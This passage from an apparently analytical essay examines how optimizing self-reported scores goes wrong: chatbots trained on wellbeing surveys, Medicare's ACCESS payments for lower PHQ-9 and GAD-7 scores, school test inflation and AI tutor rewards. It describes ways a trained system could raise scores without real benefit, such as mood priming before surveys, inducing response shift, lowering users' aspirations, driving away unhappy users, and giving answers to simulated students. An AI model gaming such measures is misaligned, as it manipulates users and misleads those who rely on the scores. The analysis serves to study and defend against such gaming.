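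But the correction requires a survey answer, which many users won't give. If the developer uses the last prediction in place of the missing score, the total is +4 and the system is rewarded for fooling the value model. The value model is then a reward model with a longer horizon, and developers can overoptimize it in the same way. Even if every user answers, the cancellation only protects against errors in the predictions, so any error in the survey score itself still affects training.

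The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole conversations and preferring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Nobody has to work out which reply made the difference, but the developer has to wait for the outcomes, and most of them are still self-reported.

### The objections and the problem of gaming

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that ordinary preference training is the right default. Anderson and colleagues reply that it can stay the default because the new mode is optional. The second is that the mode is paternalistic. They reply that users would choose the role, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to switch it off, but they admit that defaults and labels still steer people. The third is that it would be better to fix the product around the model and leave the training alone. They doubt that this would last, because a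 model trained for approval would keep working against the fix. The fourth is that surveys are noisy and raise privacy problems. They respond with the comparison to engagement and retention, and add that providers should collect little data, and only with consent.

None of these replies is about gaming. The one about noise comes closest, but random noise only slows training, whereas training can exploit a stable influence on people's answers. Consent could even make this worse, because people who choose a wellbeing mode and agree to follow-up surveys probably hope that it works, and that hope can raise the wellbeing they report.

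Other parts of the proposal would help more. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, and want providers to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update. A rerun is informative as long as the model wasn't trained on the same questions. The limits on manipulation work only if someone can detect manipulation without relying on users' answers.

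Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) are more cautious in *Optimising for Flourishing*. They propose measuring physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing with questionnaires and behavioural and administrative records, and they don't let a gain in one area cancel an unacceptable loss in another. They mention Goodhart-type failure as a design concern and don't claim that their measure is ready to use as a reward function for AI. The administrative records seem especially useful here, because a chatbot can't change a record of unpaid rent by persuading the user that things are going well.

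### What AI use does to wellbeing scores

Before optimizing a wellbeing score, a developer would want to know how much chatbots change it when they aren't trained to. Four recent studies tested chatbots that no developer had trained to raise scores on the researchers' scales. The results can't show a scale being gamed, but they give an idea of how large an effect might be without gaming.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which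 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is a survey of about 2,000 users of its chatbot Claude, without random assignment. The detailed figures for this survey come from Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the full report. The table gives the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets and SD for standard deviations.

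| Study | Comparison | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice against hobby chat (randomized) | −0.09 on the combined score (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 after 2–3 weeks (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding chatbot (randomized) | Mood after conversations 2.5 percentage points better | After four weeks, emotional health 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05), social health +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |
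| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI against one day (randomized) | Loneliness −0.10 SD, no significant change in emotional state or general wellbeing | Loneliness −0.16 SD two weeks after the break ended |
| Anthropic | Users with different habits, then the same users over time (correlational) | Deliberate use went with higher wellbeing, amount of use showed no clear link | Sense of competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12 in six months |

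The negative result for personal advice comes from a comparison with hobby chats. Luettgau and colleagues report that conversations gave people a temporary lift whatever the topic, so personal advice may have given a smaller one. Everybody in the study talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how either group would have felt without a conversation. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later reported following the advice, and they had gained more wellbeing than those who didn't follow it. But people who followed advice about hobbies had gained at least as much. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

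In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. These versions also left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company choosing by first-day ratings or by demand would have picked a relationship-seeking version, even though the wellbeing scales showed no benefit from it.

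The result on loneliness is the best evidence that ordinary AI use can affect one of these scales over time, since participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. People who gave it up reported meeting more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. However, participants knew how long they had gone without it. Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day break partly to make both groups feel they were in the same kind of study, which reduces the effect of expectations but can't remove it. Dropout was also unequal, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey of the break, compared with 74% of the control group. An analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

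The loneliness result also shows that the choice of scale can change the finding. A company that tracked only general wellbeing would have concluded that the break had no effect.

The survey of Claude users is harder to interpret. Huxiu reports a correlation of 0.36 between how deliberately people used AI and how they saw themselves, the strongest of four such correlations. But people who feel in control of their lives may well feel in control of their AI use too, and a habit of giving positive answers would raise both scores. The fall in competence has no comparison group, so it could be unrelated to Claude. It was about three times as large among users aged 18 to 24, a difference worth testing in an experiment.

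Feeds seem to have effects of a similar size. Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, relative to the scores of people who left for only one week.

These are small numbers for an optimizer to work with. If totals on Diener's scale have a standard deviation of about 4.6, as in the two-item example, 0.1 standard deviations is about half a point. The average would rise by that much if half of the users rated one of the five statements one point higher.

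### How a self-report can rise without a better life

A system can raise wellbeing scores by half a point in several easy ways. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever tends to come before higher answers.

Passing mood is the most obvious influence on wellbeing scores apart from people's circumstances. Replications have mostly found that it has little effect on established scales, but the half-point difference that Luettgau and colleagues found right after the conversation is also small. A person's circumstances hardly change in 20 minutes, so that difference must largely reflect how people felt as they answered. If a survey opens when the conversation ends, replies that finish with a joke or a compliment will tend to precede higher scores. A feed could also raise scores by showing several funny animal videos just before the survey.

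Expectations take longer to build. A chatbot that often remarks on users' progress gives them a reason to report progress, whether or not they have made any. Users may also want to please whoever is asking, even if it is software. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, even though this took extra time. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to one only once, though this comparison was not randomized. If the chatbot itself presents the wellbeing survey, this courtesy may affect the answers.

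#### Response shift

People with serious illnesses often rate their quality of life about as highly as healthy people do. In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz explained such results by *response shift*, a change in what a person's answer means. It can take three forms:

- In *recalibration*, the person's standard for a given answer changes. Someone whose chatbot has spent a month describing how many people struggle may give a 6 to a life that used to get a 5.
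- *Reprioritization* is a change in what matters to the person. If a user's conversations about family go better than those about work, the chatbot may keep returning to family, and the user may come to care less about a stalled career.
- *Reconceptualization* changes how the person understands the question. After enough talk of acceptance, being satisfied with life might come to mean being at peace with it.

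Frans Oort showed in 2005 how to look for these changes with the same item model that invariance tests use. Recalibration changes the intercepts or error variances, reprioritization changes the size of the loadings, and reconceptualization changes which items load on the construct. This works best for a questionnaire with separate items for topics such as pain, mobility and mood. But all five of Diener's statements are about life as a whole. A user who now cares more about family than work weighs them differently before answering, so all five loadings can stay the same.

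Researchers can also use a *then-test*, which asks people to rate their earlier state again by their current standards. If a user answered 4 in March and 6 in June, but in June also rates March a 6, their standards have probably changed more than their life has. But people misremember, and a chatbot that has told a user for three months that they are recovering may lead them to remember March as worse than it was. The then-test would count the whole difference between the June rating and the remembered March rating as real improvement.

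Response shift can be welcome. Many people are glad to have adapted to a disability, and some therapies try to bring about this kind of change. But a training algorithm would favour changing a person's criteria over changing their life whenever that raised the score more easily, regardless of which the person wanted.

#### Lower aspirations, well-timed surveys and missing people

Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by happiness because people in lasting hardship often learn to want very little. A chatbot could likewise lead someone in a dull job to want less. It could help them apply for other jobs, but that takes months and usually brings rejections. Telling them that hardly anyone loves their work may immediately make their life seem closer to their ideal. A feed could have the same effect by showing them people with worse jobs.

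The timing of the survey affects which reply training favours. Imagine that applying for jobs lowers the user's score by 2 points for three months and then leaves it 4 points above where it started, while the consoling remark adds 1 point for a few weeks. The remark scores 3 points higher in a survey after two weeks, but applying for jobs scores 4 points higher after six months. A company could choose a flattering time by accident. If its product team tests different survey invitations to get more responses, it may find that people respond most often after a pleasant conversation and start sending surveys then.

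An average can also rise because unhappy people stop answering. If half of users score 26 and half score 18, the average is 22. If 60% of the higher scorers but only 30% of the lower scorers answer the follow-up survey, the average rises to 23.3 even though nobody's score has changed. An update that makes a chatbot respond to every complaint with relentless cheer could have this effect by driving away the people who complain most.

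Follow-up surveys normally lose this many respondents. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 37% answered again about a year later. In Anthropic's survey, 28% returned after six months. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the losses by modeling who comes back, but such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who don't. Of the 439 returning users, 108 had given up chatbots. The researchers kept them in the analysis and counted their use as zero, whereas a company that surveys only its active users would have left them out without noticing.

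### What an average of ordinal answers means

Even if everyone answered honestly and nobody dropped out, the survey answers might not show which of two chatbots has happier users, because they are *ordinal*. This means that a 6 is higher than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

| Answer | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 30% | 10% |
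| Neutral | 20% | 55% |
| Satisfied | 50% | 35% |

If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, the new version scores higher, 2.25 to 2.20. But if the gap between neutral and satisfied is really much larger, so that satisfied counts as 5, the old version scores higher, 3.20 to 2.95.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang took this objection further in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). People who tick the same answer can still differ in happiness, so researchers have to make assumptions about how it is distributed. A common one is that it follows a normal distribution in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But an equally good fit to the answers comes from stretching the scale, so that happiness h becomes exp(ch) for some positive number c. The average of the stretched values is

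exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

As c grows, σ matters more relative to μ, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the higher average on the transformed scale, even if its original mean was lower. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead favours the group with the smaller spread. Unless the spreads are exactly equal, one of these two transformations can reverse any ranking. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible.

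Other economists have answered them in several ways. Some compare medians, whose ranking stays the same however anyone stretches the scale. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that many of the reversals would require people to use the scale very unevenly. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald then found that people's ratings of, for example, their job or partner predict whether they will leave, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This suggests that the steps on the scale are roughly equal, at least in ordinary surveys.

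These replies greatly weaken the objection for research, but an optimizer acts on whatever coding it is given. If every step counts equally, it will favor the users who are easiest to move by one step. If the company targets the median, helping someone who remains below the median doesn't improve the score. Kaiser and Oswald's straight line also comes from people whose answers no AI system was trying to raise. A company can at least check whether the new version has fewer users at or below every answer on the scale. If it does, no recoding of the answers can reverse the result, although Bond and Lang's point about differences between people who give the same answer still applies.

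### The argument over national happiness indexes

Economists had a similar argument about governments before anyone proposed training chatbots on wellbeing. In 2013 Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argued that a national happiness index would stop being trustworthy once it became a policy goal. Governments would have reason to manipulate it, for instance by changing the questions or leaving unhappy groups out of the sample. Citizens would have reason to answer strategically, perhaps by understating their happiness to get more help. Frey and Gallus thought governments should use happiness research to improve the conditions in which people pursue happiness, rather than try to maximize the index.

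One reply is that unemployment and inflation figures create the same temptations, and many countries keep those figures useful by having an independent statistics office produce them. Another is that hardly anyone has a reason to lie in a large anonymous survey, because a single answer has practically no effect on policy. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people about their life satisfaction since 2011 without the series becoming worthless, though this is weak evidence because no minister's budget depends on the result.

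Neither reply carries over well to a chatbot company. It can write the survey, choose the sample and profit from a high average, which combines the roles of the government and the statistics office. Its users also have more influence than citizens do, because one user's answer may change how their own personalized chatbot behaves the next day. Somebody who misses an older, warmer version therefore has a reason to report being unhappy.

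Frey and Gallus's own recommendation is easier to apply. A company could use wellbeing research to decide, for example, whether to suggest breaks during long conversations or encourage users to ask a friend, without rewarding any team or model based on the average wellbeing score.

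## Payment for lower depression and anxiety scores

Since July 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid some providers based partly on how many of their patients report fewer symptoms of depression or anxiety. Patients report their symptoms on two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7.

### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks how often nine problems have bothered the person over the past two weeks. These match the nine symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose major depression, including loss of interest, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder) asks about seven problems, such as uncontrollable worry. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The figures below come from the studies that introduced the PHQ-9 (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams,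 2001) and the GAD-7 (Spitzer and colleagues, 2006).

| | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of totals | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Cut-offs | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.86–0.89 | 0.92 |
| Retest reliability | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| People with the disorder who score 10 or more | 88% | 89% |
| People without it who score below 10 | 88% | 82% |

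The last two rows check the questionnaires against an interview with a mental-health professional. The results support using the questionnaires to find likely cases in ordinary clinics and grade their severity. Later studies found that PHQ-9 scores fall as patients recover, and researchers often treat a 5-point change as meaningful. But nobody's pay depended on the answers in the original studies. The PHQ-9 retest figure comes from patients who answered twice within 48 hours, so it is a poor guide to comparing scores many months apart.

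### How ACCESS pays

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the new scheme ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). It is a voluntary ten-year test of paying technology-supported providers for results, and it also covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic pain.

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the payment terms through 2027. A provider can earn up to $180 for a patient's first year of care for depression or anxiety, and up to $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient owes the rest, which the provider may waive. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly instalments and withholds the other half ($72 of $144 in the first year) until the year is over.

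To qualify for the first-year rate, a patient must score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7. Every patient answers both questionnaires and must meet the target on each to count as a success. A score that started at 10 or more must fall by 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 points on the GAD-7. A score that started below 10 only has to end below 10. A patient who starts with 14 on the PHQ-9 and 6 on the GAD-7 therefore counts as a success if both final scores are 9, even though their anxiety score has risen.

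A provider earns the full amount if at least half of its patients succeed. In its request for applications, CMS explains that the payment shrinks in proportion below that rate, so a 40% success rate earns 80% of the full amount, but the payment never falls below half of the full amount. For 100 first-year patients, Medicare pays at most $14,400. Each additional success between 25 and 50 adds $288, twice the most Medicare pays for one patient for the year, and successes beyond 50 add nothing.

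The provider itself gives patients the questionnaires, online, by phone or on paper. It must submit starting scores within 60 days of enrolment and further scores about every three months. CMS uses the quarterly scores only for monitoring and auditing, though a provider that submits them late can lose credit for the patient. CMS accepts final scores from day 185 to day 425 after enrolment.

At the end, patients also answer one question, the Patient Global Impression of Change, on a 7-point scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". CMS requires the answer but sets no target for it. The WHODAS 2.0, a 12-item World Health Organization questionnaire on everyday functioning, is optional for now.

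For its evaluation, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group in the first year. People in the control group can't join that part of ACCESS for 12 months but keep their usual Medicare benefits.

### Providers that use AI

A provider paid $15 a month per patient can't offer much time with a therapist. A critic quoted in Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* found the payments disappointing and not yet viable. Officials intended the rates to require efficiency, and Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said at a launch event that providers would need to use technology efficiently (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*).

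In April, CMS (2026) published the names of more than 150 accepted applicants. Several of those accepted for depression and anxiety are known for AI products. Wysa and Slingshot AI make mental-health chatbots, Limbic makes AI tools for therapy services, Headspace has an AI companion called Ebb, and Jimini Health combines clinicians with an AI assistant. CMS listed only names and conditions, so it isn't clear which applicants use AI with Medicare patients. Acceptance also did not guarantee participation.

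No results are available yet. The first patients enrolled in July 2026, so final scores can't arrive before January 2027. CMS is already planning to expand the approach. Its November roadmap includes outcome-based payment for AI-enabled chronic care, with ACCESS as one way to deliver it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*). Private insurers covering 165 million people have also pledged to adopt similar payments, according to Payerchin.

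### Improvement by chance

Some patients will meet the target without getting better. Suppose that PHQ-9 scores among applicants have a standard deviation of 5, and that a particular patient's usual level of depression doesn't change. If the retest reliability is r, the difference between two of this patient's scores has a standard deviation of

5 × √(2(1 − r)).

That is 2.8 points at a reliability of 0.84, and 4.5 points at 0.6, which allows for ordinary ups and downs over several months. If the errors are normally distributed, the score falls by at least 5 points in 4% of such patients at the higher reliability and 13% at the lower one.

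Suppose the provider gives the questionnaire three times during the final window and the lowest score counts. If the three errors are independent, the chances rise to 9% and 28%. The chances are the same if the provider simply submits the first score that meets the target, retesting up to twice if needed, without deliberately picking the lowest.

The entry requirement raises them further, because people who score 10 or more on a given day are disproportionately likely to be having a bad fortnight, and their next score will tend to be lower whatever the provider does. The lower half of the table assumes that applicants average 10, so half qualify. If fewer qualified, the effect would be larger.

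| Unchanged patients who show a 5-point fall | Reliability 0.84 | Reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, one final score | 4% | 13% |
| All applicants, lowest of three | 9% | 28% |
| Only those who scored 10 or more, one final score | 6% | 21% |
| Only those who scored 10 or more, lowest of three | 13% | 41% |

ACCESS pays in full at a 50% success rate. If 6% of patients would meet the target by chance, which is the most favourable case for the measure, a provider would have to help about 47% of its patients to reach 50%. If 41% would meet it by chance, helping 15% would be enough. These figures are too generous to the provider because they ignore the GAD-7 target and assume that every patient answers.

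They also don't account for people who recover without treatment. Harvey Whiteford and colleagues estimated in a 2013 meta-analysis that 53% of untreated cases of major depression remit within a year. Remission isn't the same as a 5-point fall, and many of the people studied were on waiting lists or in primary care, so the figure may not apply to Medicare patients. Still, it is close enough to the 50% threshold that a provider could earn full payment even if its treatment did little.

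### What happened in the United Kingdom

The UK tied payment to these questionnaires much earlier. From 2006 to 2013, its pay-for-performance scheme for general practitioners, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, paid practices to measure the severity of newly diagnosed depression with the PHQ-9 or one of two alternatives. From 2009 it also paid for a second measurement some weeks later. Payment did not depend on the scores, so practices had no financial reason to want lower ones.

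How severe a patient's depression appears under the scheme can depend on which questionnaire the doctor uses. Tony Kendrick and colleagues examined the records of about 2,300 patients in 2009. The PHQ-9 classed 84% of the patients who took it as moderately to severely depressed, compared with 56% for the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale. Doctors treated the two groups at similar rates, so they seem to have relied on their own judgement as well as the score. Some doctors apparently also recorded "low mood" instead of depression, which kept a patient out of the scheme's count.

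England's talking-therapy service, which began in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies, is closer to ACCESS because it has a target for the scores themselves. It counts patients as recovered if they start at or above the cut-off on at least one questionnaire (10 on the PHQ-9, 8 on the GAD-7) and finish below both cut-offs. The target was a 50% recovery rate, and the national rate rose from 45% in 2014–15 to 52% in 2018–19.

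A fall from 10 to 9 can count as recovery under this rule. The service therefore also reports *reliable improvement*, which requires a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, without a reliable worsening on the other. The national targets have used such measures since 2024. The PHQ-9 threshold is 6 points because, at the reliability of 0.84 in the earlier example, only 5% of patients whose condition hasn't changed would have their score move by more than about 5.5 points in either direction. ACCESS uses a lower threshold of 5 points.

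The clearest documented distortion in England came from missing scores. When services collected questionnaires only at the start and end of treatment, many patients never completed the last one, and these patients had improved less than the others. In response, the service asked for scores at every session, so it nearly always has a last score for people who complete a course, defined as two or more sessions. But about 1.1 million people started treatment in 2018–19 and about 580,000 completed a course, so the recovery rate covers a much smaller group than everyone who sought help.

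Deliberate gaming is harder to establish. Some therapists have alleged, in personal accounts and in surveys with self-selected respondents, that managers pressed them to inflate recovery figures. No national audit appears to have shown how common this was. Michael Scott, a psychologist, interviewed 90 former patients and concluded in 2018 that about 9% had fully recovered, far below the official rate. But he met them through personal-injury claims and used a stricter standard, so the difference can't be attributed to gaming.

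Measuring outcomes probably also improved care. When David Clark and colleagues compared English services in 2018, those with shorter waits, more sessions per patient and fewer missed appointments had better results, which gave the weaker services something to copy. In a trial published the same year, Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues randomly assigned 77 therapists to two groups, one of which was warned when a patient's scores were worse than expected. Those patients ended up with somewhat milder symptoms if their therapist got the warnings.

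Both studies judged success by the questionnaires the therapists were already using. A 2015 trial in Beijing by Tong Guo and colleagues avoided this by using raters who didn't know which treatment the patients had received. The trial included 120 patients with depression. Among those whose doctors adjusted medication according to regular scores, 74% recovered, compared with 29% of those under standard care. A larger British trial, published by Kendrick and colleagues in 2024, found no significant difference in depression after 12 weeks when general practitioners used the PHQ-9 to monitor patients, though quality of life was slightly better at 26 weeks.

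So the benefit seems to depend on what clinicians do with the scores. None of these trials paid anyone for lower scores. A therapist who only wants feedback has good reason to want an accurate score, even if it is bad, and paying for lower scores can weaken that reason.

### How well the ACCESS rules protect the scores

CMS's rules for blood pressure limit the effect of chance. Each submission must average at least three time-stamped readings transmitted by a validated cuff, and nobody may enter values by hand. CMS also allows for patients whose blood pressure is high only in a clinic. If a patient enrolled solely because of reported hypertension and later readings don't confirm it, the patient leaves the scheme and the provider keeps at most two months of payments.

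Depression scores have neither protection, because one high score admits a patient and one low score can complete the year. Averaging three independent readings for the starting score and three for the final score would cut the share of unchanged patients showing a 5-point fall from 13% to under 3% at the lower reliability. Each patient would have to fill out four more short questionnaires.

The timing rules make chance more of a problem. In its original request for applications, CMS wanted final measurements at the end of the 12 months, even from patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure improvements lasted. The later payment rules let a provider report success about six months in, and a relapse afterwards doesn't cancel the payment, though CMS will see later scores and can use them in audits. The reporting system also supports multiple submissions in one period. If any of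 them can count, a provider can keep submitting scores until the patient has a good fortnight.

Providers can easily buy tools for frequent testing. Videra Health's *The Behavioral Health Measurement Workflow CMS ACCESS Was Designed to Pay For* (2026) advertises an AI platform that collects depression and anxiety scores as often as a provider likes. Frequent testing helps providers notice when a patient gets worse, but it also makes it just as easy to find a low score to report. CMS could keep the benefit and reduce this risk by choosing the date of the final questionnaire at random and counting only the score from that date.

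ACCESS counts patients who leave or stop responding as failures, so a provider can't raise its success rate by driving away people who are doing badly. In this respect it is stricter than the English recovery rate. But patients who become ineligible drop out of the count, and CMS excludes people with suicidal thoughts from this part of the scheme. Excluding them is sensible for safety, though some of the patients who deteriorate most might then never count as failures.

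Selective enrolment is a harder problem. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out that payments don't vary with how ill a patient is. A target relative to the patient's own starting score gives providers less reason to avoid severe cases than a fixed target would. But it also rewards enrolling people at their worst moment, for instance through an advertisement that appears after a late-night search for help. Providers also have a reason to prefer patients with only one high score, since those with two have to improve on both. The baseline resets each year, so someone whose scores swing widely could count as improved more than once.

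To guard against coaching, CMS fixes the wording, order and layout of the questionnaires, forbids preselected answers and can demand screenshots. These rules stop a provider from tampering with the form, but not from influencing the patient beforehand. A patient reaches the target by changing five answers from "more than half the days" to "several days". A chatbot might achieve this by helping the patient sleep and get out of the house, or by getting the patient to recall the good days of the past two weeks in the ten minutes before the questionnaire. Months of conversation could also cause a response shift, in which the patient stops counting a flat, tired day as a bad one.

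The question about overall change can't distinguish these cases, because a patient persuaded of their progress will report it there too. CMS plans to use the answers to work out how large a fall in score patients consider meaningful. If chatbots inflate those answers, small falls will look more meaningful than they are, and CMS could set the target too low. The WHODAS 2.0 would be a better check because it covers activities such as household tasks and getting around, though it is still a self-report that the provider collects.

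An assessment by an outside clinician would help more, but the payment rules slightly discourage it. A provider can lose money if more than 10% of its patients start certain services elsewhere for the same condition, and CMS counts psychiatric diagnostic evaluations as one of those services. The rule is meant to avoid paying twice for the same care.

The scores may also influence which products reach the market. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot that lets ACCESS providers use some digital devices the Food and Drug Administration has not yet authorized. Data from the pilot may support a later application, so the makers of an AI therapy product could apply with PHQ-9 results they had a financial interest in improving.

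The control group is the strongest safeguard. In both groups, scores tend to return to their usual level and some patients recover without treatment, so comparing the groups can remove these effects, provided that CMS measures both in the same way. CMS plans to use surveys and insurance claims. A chatbot could still influence how its users answer the surveys, but claims for hospital stays or emergency visits don't depend on how a patient fills in a form.

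But the comparison is designed to judge ACCESS as a whole. A provider with 500 eligible applicants would have only about 50 people in its control group, too few for a precise estimate of its own effect. The payment formula doesn't use the control group, so a provider whose patients did no better than the controls would still be paid in full if half of those patients met their targets.

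## Learning tests, from school accountability to AI tutors

The Medicare scheme is too new to have results, but schools have been under pressure to raise test scores for decades. Researchers can often compare those scores with a second test that nobody prepared for, so the strongest evidence on score inflation comes from schools.

### State tests and the national assessment

In the United States the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Individual pupils and schools don't get NAEP scores, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. A state's own tests, by contrast, can affect how the state rates a school. If pupils have learned more mathematics, scores on both tests should rise.

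Scores on state tests have often risen much faster than scores on NAEP. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which the state gains were two to six times as large. If the NAEP gains were the real ones, between half and five sixths of the progress on the state tests was inflation. In one state, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores didn't rise at all. In New York, the average on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as its NAEP average did over a four-year span that included them. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents said publicly that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests.

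NAEP is an imperfect check because it doesn't cover quite the same material as any state's test, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. If they try equally little every year, though, the trend is still informative. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, accepts that a gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation, but finds many of these results hard to explain any other way.

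The inflation also seems to be worst for the pupils who most need help. Several studies that Koretz and colleagues review found that low-income, Black and Hispanic pupils were catching up on state tests but not on low-stakes ones. In New York, the racial gap in mathematics scores narrowed because Black and Hispanic pupils improved on the standards that the test covered most predictably. Schools also concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark, known as "bubble students", whose extra progress on state tests doesn't show up on low-stakes tests either. An AI tutor trained to raise the pass rate would have the same incentive to focus on these pupils and neglect the rest.

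### A randomized trial in Kenya

Comparing scores on two tests can't show whether the incentive caused the gap between them. The economists Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested the effect of teacher incentives with a randomized trial in rural Kenya, published in 2010. For two years, teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools, chosen at random, could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well or improved on the district exams. Pupils who missed the exams counted as low scorers, so a school couldn't gain by keeping its weakest pupils at home.

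By the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams than pupils in the other schools. But they did no better on a separate exam that didn't count toward the prizes. Teachers in the prize schools were absent as often as other teachers and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. After the prizes ended, the advantage on the district exams disappeared.

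The effect was much smaller than some of the American gaps, perhaps because the prizes were modest and temporary. But the schools were randomly assigned, so the trial is better evidence that rewarding a score can raise it without a matching rise in learning.

### Is lax security the real cause?

In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, found that elementary pupils in every US state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that researchers have blamed the wrong cause for these scores. School districts bought the tests and gave them without outside supervision. They could see the questions beforehand, allow extra time, use the same form year after year and even score the tests themselves.

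Only one of the tests carried formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, so Phelps classes the others as low-stakes. In Cannell's data, score inflation was greatest in states whose pupils generally did poorly, whether or not the state also had a high-stakes test. Phelps attributes the inflation to lax security and argues that researchers could blame high stakes only because they stretched the term to include newspaper coverage.

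Phelps is right that cheating deserves more attention. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. However, they also found that cheating responded strongly to incentives. Lax security makes cheating possible, but people still need a reason to do it. Cannell's superintendents had one, because they could advertise the scores as evidence of their own performance. So his data show that scores can be inflated without the threat of legal penalties, but they don't show that this happens without any pressure.

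Weak security also can't account for the pattern in New York. Leaked answers would help pupils as much on unusual questions as on predictable ones, yet the gains that narrowed the racial gap were on predictable material. Much test preparation requires no breach of security. Neal points out that a test often repeats a fifth or more of the previous year's questions to keep scores comparable, which gives teachers a good reason to collect old papers. In the Kenyan trial, both groups of schools took the same district exams, so different security rules are unlikely to explain the result, although some teachers may have exploited weak rules to win prizes.

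The same distinction matters for AI tutors. A developer can keep the exam questions out of a tutor's training data, which prevents the equivalent of leaked answers. But if the reward depends on the exam score, the tutor can still learn which topics and question styles raise that score.

### How a tutor's reward is built

Coaching does less harm when a test only has to rank people, as with the job applicants' questionnaires. Neal makes this point about the Graduate Record Exam, which American universities use in admissions. The point holds as long as the ablest applicants learn test-taking strategies just as easily as the others. Coaching does more harm when test scores are used to reward teaching, because the reward has to improve the teaching itself.

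A developer needs a reward that is available soon after each lesson. The table lists four common choices and the easiest way to raise each one.

| Reward | What it measures | Easiest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice accuracy | Exercises the student gets right while using the tutor | Set easy exercises, or put the answer in the hint |
| Post-test | Score on a test soon after the lesson | Drill the tested question types and skip everything else |
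| Simulated student's success | Whether a model playing the student solves the problem after the conversation | Tell it the answer |
| Judge's rating | A language model's opinion of the tutor's replies | Write replies that look like good teaching |

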